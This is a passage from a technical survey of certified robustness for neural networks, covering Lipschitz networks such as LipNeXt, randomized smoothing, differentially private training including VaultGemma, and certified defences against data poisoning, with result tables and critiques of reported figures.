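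Tuning matters as much as the choice of method. The MTL-IBP network in the table has a certified accuracy of 64.41%, but Ladner and colleagues report another MTL-IBP network of similar design with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, both higher than AD-CERT's figures.

These certificates also take a lot of computation. For the AD-CERT network at 2/255, training took about 7 hours, and certifying the test images took 3 days on part of one graphics processor. The network was 68.39% accurate under AutoAttack, so the proofs left only about 3% of images undecided. Larger networks are harder to certify. A wider version of the MTL-IBP network reached 85.37% clean accuracy, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of the images. The network's certified accuracy was only 60.28%, and its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between that and 74.6%.

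### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

SortNet, the exception at 8/255, is a Lipschitz network for L-infinity changes. Its units calculate distances instead of applying ReLUs, and its output can never change by more than the input does. It does much worse than AD-CERT at 2/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it certifies 18.18% of images at 1/255, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT. Most other Lipschitz networks are designed for L2 changes.

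The certificate itself is a single division. Suppose a network has one output, f(x), and chooses between two labels according to whether the output is positive or negative. If its Lipschitz constant is at most K, an attack of size r can change the output by at most K × r. The label is therefore safe up to a radius of

R = |f(x)| / K

If the network's output is 0.6 and its Lipschitz constant K is 2, the certified radius is 0.3. With more than two labels, the program divides the top label's lead over each other label by the Lipschitz constant of that lead, and takes the smallest result as the radius.

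The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper limit, but this limit can be extremely loose, as with PixelDP's sensitivity bounds. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every distance unchanged. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

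Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so every distance stays the same and the product of the constants is exactly 1. The matrices are hard to keep orthogonal during training, because an ordinary training step changes each weight separately and breaks this property. Earlier designers trained ordinary weights and converted them into orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices at every step. The conversions required a lot of computation, and most of these networks had no more than 32 million parameters. According to Hu and colleagues, making them larger soon brought little improvement.

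### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to remove this cost. Instead of converting ordinary weights, each training step multiplies an orthogonal matrix X by a small rotation:

new X = X × exp(A)

The matrix A contains the direction and size of the step, and its form guarantees that exp(A) is orthogonal. The exact exponential is slow to compute, but large networks train in small steps, so the first few terms of its series are usually enough:

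exp(A) ≈ I + A + ½A²

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. For a rotation in a plane by 0.03 radians, these three terms change lengths by about one part in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images.

An image classifier must also combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture. Most networks do this with convolutions, which compute weighted sums over small patches. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that acts on one channel (one layer of numbers covering the picture) and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight of 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts a quarter of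 its channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The largest LipNeXt networks have 1 and 2 billion parameters. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of earlier Lipschitz networks. BRONet is the design by Lai and colleagues, and LiResNet is an earlier one by some of the LipNeXt team. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius.

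| Network | Parameters | L2 radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet with synthetic training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
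| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), the larger LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 percentage points more images than the best BRONet, but its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. That BRONet has less than a twentieth of the parameters but was trained with extra images. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has more than twice LiResNet's clean accuracy and certifies 8.2 points more images, though still far fewer than the 37% that Cohen and colleagues certified with smoothing.

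LipNeXt trains quickly for its size. On a machine with eight H100 graphics processors, one pass through the training images takes 8.9 minutes with 1 billion parameters and 17.8 minutes with 2 billion. BRONet takes 10.5 minutes with only 86 million. LipNeXt uses mostly matrix multiplications, which these processors do quickly with 16-bit numbers. BRONet's convolutions need complex numbers at higher precision, and LiResNet sometimes produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format.

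### Width, depth and data

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy at a radius of 1. They trained smaller networks on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, varying the width (number of channels) and depth (number of blocks).

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
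| 8 | 2,048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each doubling of the number of parameters through extra width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped only up to about 64 blocks.

With the total fixed at about 1 billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the best result, 30.0%, but networks with 8 to 128 blocks were all within 1.4 points of it. The evidence for an ideal depth is weak, because the same network, with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048, scored 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in the other. That difference is larger than the whole range in the experiment with a fixed total.

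Certified accuracy improves slowly with model size. On the full ImageNet set, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised it by 1.3 points at a radius of 1. If every further doubling added the same amount, reaching 30% would take more than 100 billion parameters.

Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set. When they added synthetic images from a diffusion model, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius. BRONet had reached 87.2% and 54.5% with the same kind of extra data, so LipNeXt improved clean accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and certified accuracy by 1.3.

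## Differential privacy as a guarantee against poisoned or leaked training data

The certificates described so far cover changes to the input of a finished model. An attacker may instead poison the training data, or study the finished model to find out whose records it was trained on. Training with differential privacy limits both attacks.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a group of examples, calculates which change to the weights would reduce the loss on them, and takes a small step in that direction. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, made this procedure private. Adding noise only to the finished weights would not work well. In general nobody has a tight limit on how much one record can change those weights, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. Their method, DP-SGD, adds noise at every step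 instead:

1. Choose a random group of training examples, giving each example the same small chance of selection.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights.
3. Clip each gradient: if its L2 norm is above a limit C, scale it down to C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the total, and divide by the group size.
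5. Move the weights a small step against this noisy average.

Clipping means that adding or removing one example changes the total by at most C, however unusual the example is. With C = 1, a mislabelled picture's gradient of length 20 is shortened to length 1. If σ is 4, the noise in any direction has a standard deviation four times the most that one example can change the total. Training still works because the gradients of many examples point in similar directions and add up.

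Each step reveals a little about the data, so a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Abadi and colleagues give an example with 10,000 steps that each use about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best earlier theorem for combining steps gave ε = 9.34, and their accountant gave ε = 1.26. This lowers the factor e^ε from about 11,000 to 3.5. The training is unchanged, so here too the stronger guarantee comes from a better proof.

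### What an attacker can learn about one record

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, correctly identifying someone as a member of the training set reveals their diagnosis. Researchers measure the attack by fixing its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members, and reporting its true positive rate, the share of members it correctly identifies.

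"The attacker answers yes" is one possible set of outcomes of the training, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it directly:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify a training record as a member at most 0.74% of the time. This limit is roughly e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 3,000, so the limit exceeds 100% at that false positive rate and is useless. The bound holds even if the attacker has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and controls every other record. It also limits attempts to reconstruct a record, since anyone who can reconstruct it can also tell that it was in the training data.

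### What a few altered records can do

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used the same definition to limit poisoning. Let D₀ be the clean training set, and let the attacker alter one record at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Let S be the set of models the attacker would like to produce, such as all spam filters that let a certain message through. If the training algorithm M is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, each alteration can multiply the chance of S by at most e^ε:

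P(M(D_k) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D_(k−1)) ∈ S) ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × P(M(D₀) ∈ S)

This is why changing k entries of a database replaces ε with k × ε, a property known as group privacy. Ma and colleagues state the result for averages. They give each model a cost that is zero when the attacker fully succeeds, and write J for the average cost over the random noise in training. By the same summing of probabilities that Lecuyer and colleagues used for PixelDP,

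J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean)

The protection fades quickly as k grows. The table uses ε = 0.1, which is strong privacy by the standards of machine learning.

| Altered records | Largest factor, e^(kε) | Highest chance of an outcome that has a 1% chance with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 148 | no useful limit |
| 100 | 22,000 | no useful limit |

Equivalently, an attacker must alter at least 7 records to halve the average cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. These counts do not depend on the size of the training set, though more data makes a small ε easier to achieve. With δ = 0.00001, the additive allowance is only 0.016 percentage points after ten alterations, but after a hundred it exceeds 100 percentage points and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

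A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an attack exists, so Ma and colleagues tried attacking simple private models (logistic and ridge regression) that add noise once instead of at every step. One attack used data on 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, and pushed the model towards labelling a cluster of patients with abnormal spines as normal. Another altered 100 of 1,598 wine records, with ε = 1, to raise the predicted quality of a poor wine. The attacks became more effective as ε or the number of altered records rose, but in every experiment they did less damage than the bound allows. The researchers could not tell whether the bound was too loose or their attacks were too weak.

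### Certificates from voting

Differential privacy limits how much changing a few training records can alter the probability of any outcome of training. Other defences prove only that a single prediction stays the same, but they can often tolerate more poisoning.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and has the networks vote on every new image. A fixed formula determines each training example's part from that example alone, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part and so at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts the examples and fixes the random numbers.

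Suppose 50 networks cast 35 votes for "cat" and 10 for "dog". If 12 poisoned examples are added, they can switch at most 12 votes from cat to dog, which leaves cat ahead by 23 to 22. The prediction is therefore certified against 12 insertions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy. Each network can then learn visual features from all the images and take labels only from its own part of the data. The table shows both versions. Its last column gives the number of poisoned examples at which certified accuracy is 50%.

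| Images | Permitted attack | Networks | Clean accuracy (%) | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed labels | 50 | 90.89 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed labels | 1,000 | 89.02 | 392 |
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 93.36 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
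| Traffic signs | Changed labels | 400 | 95.80 | 176 |

More networks allow larger certificates, up to k/2, but each network learns from less data. On CIFAR-10 with 50 networks, each one sees about 1,000 images and is only 56% accurate by itself. Nine examples are less than 0.02% of the full training set. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among networks trained on separate parts of the data is still within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each network uses the learning method that needs the least data.

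### Certificates from noisy labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied smoothing to the training labels instead of the input image. In principle, the program flips each label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times and takes a vote. With two labels, if the winner's share of the votes is p, the prediction is safe against r changed labels as long as

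r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × log(q/(1 − q))]

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, the method certifies a prediction against four changed labels. Even if 100,000 classifiers were trained and all voted the same way, it would certify only 12 changes at the usual 99.9% confidence.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided sampling by using a linear classifier on fixed image features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound the share of votes for the losing label without retraining. The certificates therefore hold with certainty and take about as much computation as ordinary classification.

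One test used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker who changed at most 23 labels could make an undefended network misclassify any one of over 99% of the test images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same attack. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 50% at 175 changed labels, while voting had the same certified accuracy at 392.

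The choice between voting and differential privacy depends on what the designer wants to protect. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, point out that on data such as CIFAR-10, current techniques cannot reach high accuracy even at ε = 8. At ε = 8, one altered record can multiply the chance of an outcome by about 3,000, so voting gives a much better guarantee against poisoning. But voting gives no privacy, because each network learns from its own records without noise and may memorize them.

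### Newer poisoning proofs

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the proofs to more kinds of training and attack. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats poisoning, differential privacy and unlearning (removing a record's effect from a trained model) in one framework, and suggests combining that framework with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a sound and complete method for standard training, without added noise or voting, and claims it is the first general method of this kind. The method treats the problem as an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers.

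Measuring robustness to data poisoning exactly is likely to keep requiring a lot of computation. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of label changes that alters a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. They calculate lower and upper bounds on that number instead.

Backdoor attacks change both the training data and the test input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers both changes by training on random subsets of the data and adding noise to features, labels and test inputs. Several earlier certificates are exact special cases of this framework. The designer can specify separately how many examples the attacker may corrupt and how much they may change each one.

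### Testing privacy without a proof

DP-SGD often lowers accuracy, so developers have proposed privacy defences that seem to resist membership inference but have no formal proof. Aerni and colleagues examined how developers test these defences. The leading attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group's outputs on that record are more like the target model's. A common test runs the attack on every record and reports the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

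This average can hide a complete loss of privacy for a few people. Aerni and colleagues imagine a defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. With enough other records in the test, this defence gets an almost perfect score.

Real data shows the same effect. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and found a true positive rate of 4% across all images but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The most exposed images were mislabelled or unusual, such as a boat on land.

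Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so a smaller test uses "canaries", planted records that are about as exposed as the worst real ones. For each defence, 64 models were trained, with each of 500 canaries in the training data of half of them, and the attack was measured on the canaries alone. Using the 500 most exposed real images instead would have given 63% rather than 99.9%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few.

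They ran this test on five defences, adapting the attack or the canaries where a defence required it:

- HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores, and standard LiRA identified only 2.1% of members. An attack that used only the predicted labels for shifted and mirrored copies of each image nearly tripled that figure, even before the use of canaries.
- SELENA trains its final model on the answers of networks that never saw the image in question. A near-duplicate elsewhere in the data can still pass on a wrong label. The attack identified 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, and 52.7% when each had a duplicate.
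- DFKD trains its final model only on synthetic images. It looked like one of the most private defences in the usual test, but the attack identified 72.2% of the canaries.

The canaries also revealed far more leakage in the other two defences, RelaxLoss and a method that learns features without labels. Across all five defences, the true positive rate was from 2 to more than 50 times higher on canaries than on ordinary images.

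Aerni and colleagues then tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, without regard to its provable privacy guarantee. One version was at least 88% accurate with an ε above 3,000, and another was about 91% accurate with an ε above 100 million. Both values are too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Still, attacks had true positive rates at least 5.5 times higher against defences about as accurate as the second version. HAMP, the most private of the five, leaked ten times as much as the first version and was slightly less accurate. DFKD and SELENA reached 92% to 93% accuracy, but DP-SGD also lost its protection when tuned to reach about 92%.

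This result supports the mechanism of DP-SGD rather than its proof, because clipping and noise limited the influence of unusual records even when there was too little noise for the proof to give a useful ε. The evidence still comes from an attack test on one image collection, and Aerni and colleagues knew of no attack adapted to DP-SGD that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. A stronger attack could raise the figures for DP-SGD too.

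### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes private training on a much larger scale. Google's VaultGemma language model has 1 billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy (DP) from the start. Developers often apply DP only to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. Sinha and colleagues object that this leaves the original training text unprotected, including anything the model has already memorized.

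The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not to a whole document or a person. A long document can fill several sequences, and the same document can enter the training data up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Each training step averages over about 518,000 sequences to keep the effect of the noise small.

When information appears in five sequences, group privacy guarantees only ε = 10, which is too weak to usefully limit membership inference. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who poisons the training data with five sequences can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 22,000, the same limit as for a hundred altered records at ε = 0.1.

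The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA, everyday social situations | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

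VaultGemma scores 3 to 29 percentage points below Gemma 3, and Sinha and colleagues found it roughly comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The largest gap is in trivia, perhaps because private training suppresses facts that appear in only a few places. Privacy may not explain the whole difference, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's training data and older design.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the same three models by FactScore, the share of statements in a generated text that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, against 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2.

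Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma repeats its training text. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested reproduced some text. A random sample can miss the few most exposed passages, as the canary experiments showed for images. VaultGemma's privacy proof covers those passages too, but it limits only the effect of any single training sequence.

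## How much accuracy and computation a certificate costs

Making a model certifiable usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and computing the proof can take far longer than computing the label. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed versions of ResNet-50 classified 44% to 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Each certificate took 100,100 runs of the network.

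Certificates reduce accuracy less than they did in 2019, but they take more computation. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 has risen from 49% to 71%, but the method that reaches 71% takes more than eight times as long per image.

### Better classifiers under the same theorem

Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies a radius r if the base classifier gives the same label to at least Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, the required share is 84% for a radius of 0.5 and 98% for a radius of 1. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so one that is more accurate on noisy inputs gets larger certificates without a new proof. At the same σ, the radius grows from 0.64 to 1.16 if the right label's share rises from 90% to 99%.

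In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues used adversarial training to improve the base classifier. They searched for a change to the image that lowered the correct label's average score over several noisy copies, then trained the network on noisy copies of the changed image. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for this method of 45% of ImageNet images certified at a radius of 1 and 28% at a radius of 2. Cohen and colleagues had certified 37% and 19% at the same radii.

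This approach requires training a classifier specially for smoothing. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) avoids that by leaving an existing classifier unchanged and putting a denoiser in front of it, a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a kind of network that people normally use to generate pictures. It learns to recover images from mixtures of the form

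√α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

for many values of α. A noisy copy from randomized smoothing has the form image + σ × noise. Multiplying it by √α, with α = 1/(1 + σ²), turns it into exactly the kind of mixture the model knows. If σ is 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image, and the classifier labels it.

With this method, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without retraining either network. The best earlier result by any method was 14 percentage points lower, and denoised smoothing was 30 points lower, at about 41%. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% by training a classifier on noise, so using a pretrained classifier became the better choice only once the denoiser was good enough.

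### New methods in 2026

Emmanouilidis and colleagues tried to avoid the computation that diffusion models require. Their classifier, GENELLIPS, uses a pretrained network (an encoder) to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class's training images, giving each class an ellipsoid around its average. GENELLIPS then gives a new image the label of the class whose ellipsoid it fits best.

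If all the ellipsoids have the same shape, the certified radius is

R = m / (2 × c × L)

Here m is the best label's lead in score over the runner-up, c measures how quickly that lead can change as the features move, and L is the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image. With m = 6, c = 5 and L = 2, the radius is 0.3. The formula is valid even if the features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but a poor fit would leave fewer images with a useful radius.

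Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the constant L from samples with CLEVER, a method that can return too low a value. If the true L in the example were 4, the safe radius would be 0.15 instead of 0.3. Their figures are therefore estimates of certified accuracy, not proven lower bounds.

On CIFAR-10, GENELLIPS has a clean accuracy of 90.1% and a reported certified accuracy of 78.2% at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best other method in the comparison has a certified accuracy of 60.2%, but the comparison omits diffusion denoising on CIFAR-10. GENELLIPS also benefits from an encoder pretrained on other images.

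*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* describes HyCAS, a method that adds randomness inside the network as well as to the image. It replaces each convolution with three parallel versions. One removes fine detail, one limits how much the layer can amplify a change, and one uses randomly drawn filters. Random masks then strengthen some features more than others, and a weighted average combines the three results.

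HyCAS computes two radii for an image, one from the votes over noisy copies, as in ordinary smoothing, and the other from a Lipschitz limit of 2 on the network. Its certification algorithm returns the label with the larger radius. This is unsafe because the two radii belong to different classifiers. Suppose the vote gives "cat" with a radius of 1 and the Lipschitz classifier gives "dog" with a radius of 0.5, so the algorithm returns "cat". After an attack of size 0.8, the vote still gives "cat", but its radius may have shrunk to 0.2 while the other has grown to 0.6. The algorithm then returns "dog", although the attack was within the certified radius of 1.

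Each block of the network can double a change, so ten blocks in a row could multiply it by 1,024. The paper's main text nevertheless gives a Lipschitz limit of 2 for any stack of blocks. An appendix describes a final rescaling that would enforce this limit, but the rescaling also shrinks the score differences used to calculate the radius.

The HyCAS paper reports a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.1% at a radius of 1, but several of the results it uses for comparison must be wrong. It lists ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 at 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% for radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These figures match Cohen and colleagues' results at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so each is listed at half its true radius. On chest X-rays, the paper reports that ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 15.7% of images at a radius of 1, but with 100,000 votes no image can have a radius above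 0.95. An entry for Adaptive Randomized Smoothing at a radius of 1.5 would have needed about 7 billion unanimous votes per image.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify an encoder's features instead of a label. Many systems share the same encoder, so one guarantee could serve several of them. The method averages the features of many noisy copies and limits how far an attack can turn this average away from the original features. It measures the turn by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles. After an attack of size r, the similarity is at least

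2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ) − 1

where S is (1 + the average similarity between the noisy copies and the original) / 2. This is Cohen and colleagues' worst-case expression with S in place of the vote share. With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9, the similarity stays above 0.5 for attacks of up to 0.49.

Xia and colleagues added a small denoiser before the encoder and a correction step after it, and left the encoder unchanged. They tested three encoders on 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. For CLIP, a widely used encoder, with σ = 0.5, the additions raised the average radius within which similarity stays above 0.5 from 0.101 to 0.455. At an attack size of 0.5, they certified similarity above 0.5 for 37.2% of images. The stronger of two attacks did not push any image's similarity below 0.5, even at size 1.

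A similarity of 0.5 between the attacked and original features does not by itself guarantee the same label. Suppose a system chooses between two captions whose features have a similarity of 0.7 with each other, and the image's similarity to the right caption is higher by 0.05. By Xia and colleagues' formula, the attacked features must keep a similarity of about 0.998 with the original to guarantee the same choice. Systems that choose between similar captions would therefore get much smaller radii than the averages above.

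*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to reduce the number of runs. It approximates the network as linear near the image and uses that approximation to calculate the effect of the noise. The paper claims a nearly tenfold speed-up and a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 81.0% at an L1 radius of 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. Networks are not exactly linear, so such a result is a proof only if the calculation also bounds the approximation error.

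### Comparing methods on ImageNet

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet under L2 changes. If a row lists several clean accuracies, they are for the networks used at radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, in that order. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparisons used here. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, also uses a diffusion model.

| Method | Year | Clean (%) | Certified at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) | Certified at 2 (%) | Cost per certificate |
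|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2019 | 67, 57, 44 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 3.0 minutes |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 2019 | – | – | 45.0 | 28.0 | – |
| Diffusion denoising | 2022 | at least 71 at 0.5 | 71 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 25.6 minutes |
| DensePure | 2022 | – | – | 67.0 | 42.2 | 36.5 minutes |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 2026 | 41.0 at 1 | – | 22.4 | – | one run |
| GENELLIPS (estimated, not proven) | 2026 | – | – | 45.7 | 31.1 | 2.7 minutes |
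| HyCAS (disputable certificates) | 2026 | 72.3, 69.2, 69.2 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 24.8 | about 100,000 runs |

The times come from Emmanouilidis and colleagues. Their figure for ordinary smoothing is plausible, because Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for 100 votes, and at that rate 100,000 votes would take 2.5 minutes. Emmanouilidis and colleagues describe GENELLIPS as 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods, though their measurements give 9.4 and 13.4 times. It is only about 10% faster than ordinary smoothing.

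Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set would take 105 days at 3 minutes per image, and almost two and a half years with diffusion denoising. The HyCAS tests, like those of Cohen and colleagues, used only 500 images, so a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Choosing the best noise level for each radius can also mislead. In the first row, the 67% clean accuracy and the 37% of images certified at a radius of 1 come from different networks, but a developer has to choose one noise level before knowing how large an attack will be.

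Few of these results have been independently confirmed. Lyu and colleagues reran ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 and got a clean accuracy of 57.2%, close to the original 57%. The accuracy figures in the other rows come from the methods' developers. Lyu and colleagues, who invented Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, reported a clean accuracy of 57.4% for their version, while the HyCAS comparison gives 68.1% for the method at the same noise level.

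At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has lower clean and certified accuracy than smoothing had in 2019. Smoothing also certifies more images at small radii. At 36/255, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images. The smoothed network with σ = 0.25 certifies 49% at a radius of 0.5, so it must certify at least that many at the smaller radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz methods are criticised mainly for poor results on large image collections.

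In return, LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error and need only one run. LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so if computation grew in proportion to parameters, that run would take about as much computation as 80 ResNet-50 runs, compared with the 100,100 that smoothing needs. A venue that checks faces at the door, as in Lecuyer and colleagues' example, could use a network like this to certify its prediction for each visitor. A smoothing certificate would take three minutes, which is too long for visitors to wait.

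### Certified and empirical robustness on CIFAR-10

Smoothing is poorly suited to L-infinity attacks, because covering a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an L2 radius of 1.74. The main methods there are certified training and adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for adversarially trained models from RobustBench, which measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. The table compares some of these with the certified results that Melis and colleagues reported. All are for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, except that Athalye and colleagues tested Madry's network at an almost identical 0.031.

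| Defence | Year | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Evidence | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 2018 | 87.3 | 47 | attack | one run |
| Average of 98 adversarially trained models | 2018–2024 | 87.5 | 53.4 | attack | usually one run |
| MeanSparse, the most robust of the 98 | 2024 | 93.6 | 75.3 | attack | one run |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.8 | 40.4 | proof | one run |
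| AD-CERT | 2026 | 53.7 | 35.8 | proof | one run, plus a verifier for the certificate |

The verifier can be slow. AD-CERT's three days of verification at the smaller limit of 2/255 come to about 26 seconds per image.

MeanSparse is ahead of SortNet by 39 percentage points in clean accuracy and 35 in robust accuracy. The true gap in robust accuracy could be smaller, because MeanSparse's 75.3% is an upper bound that an adapted attack might reduce, while SortNet's figure is a lower bound. But pessimistic proofs are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because attacks and certificates gave almost the same figures for the three networks that Lai and colleagues listed at this limit. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to differences between the networks themselves.

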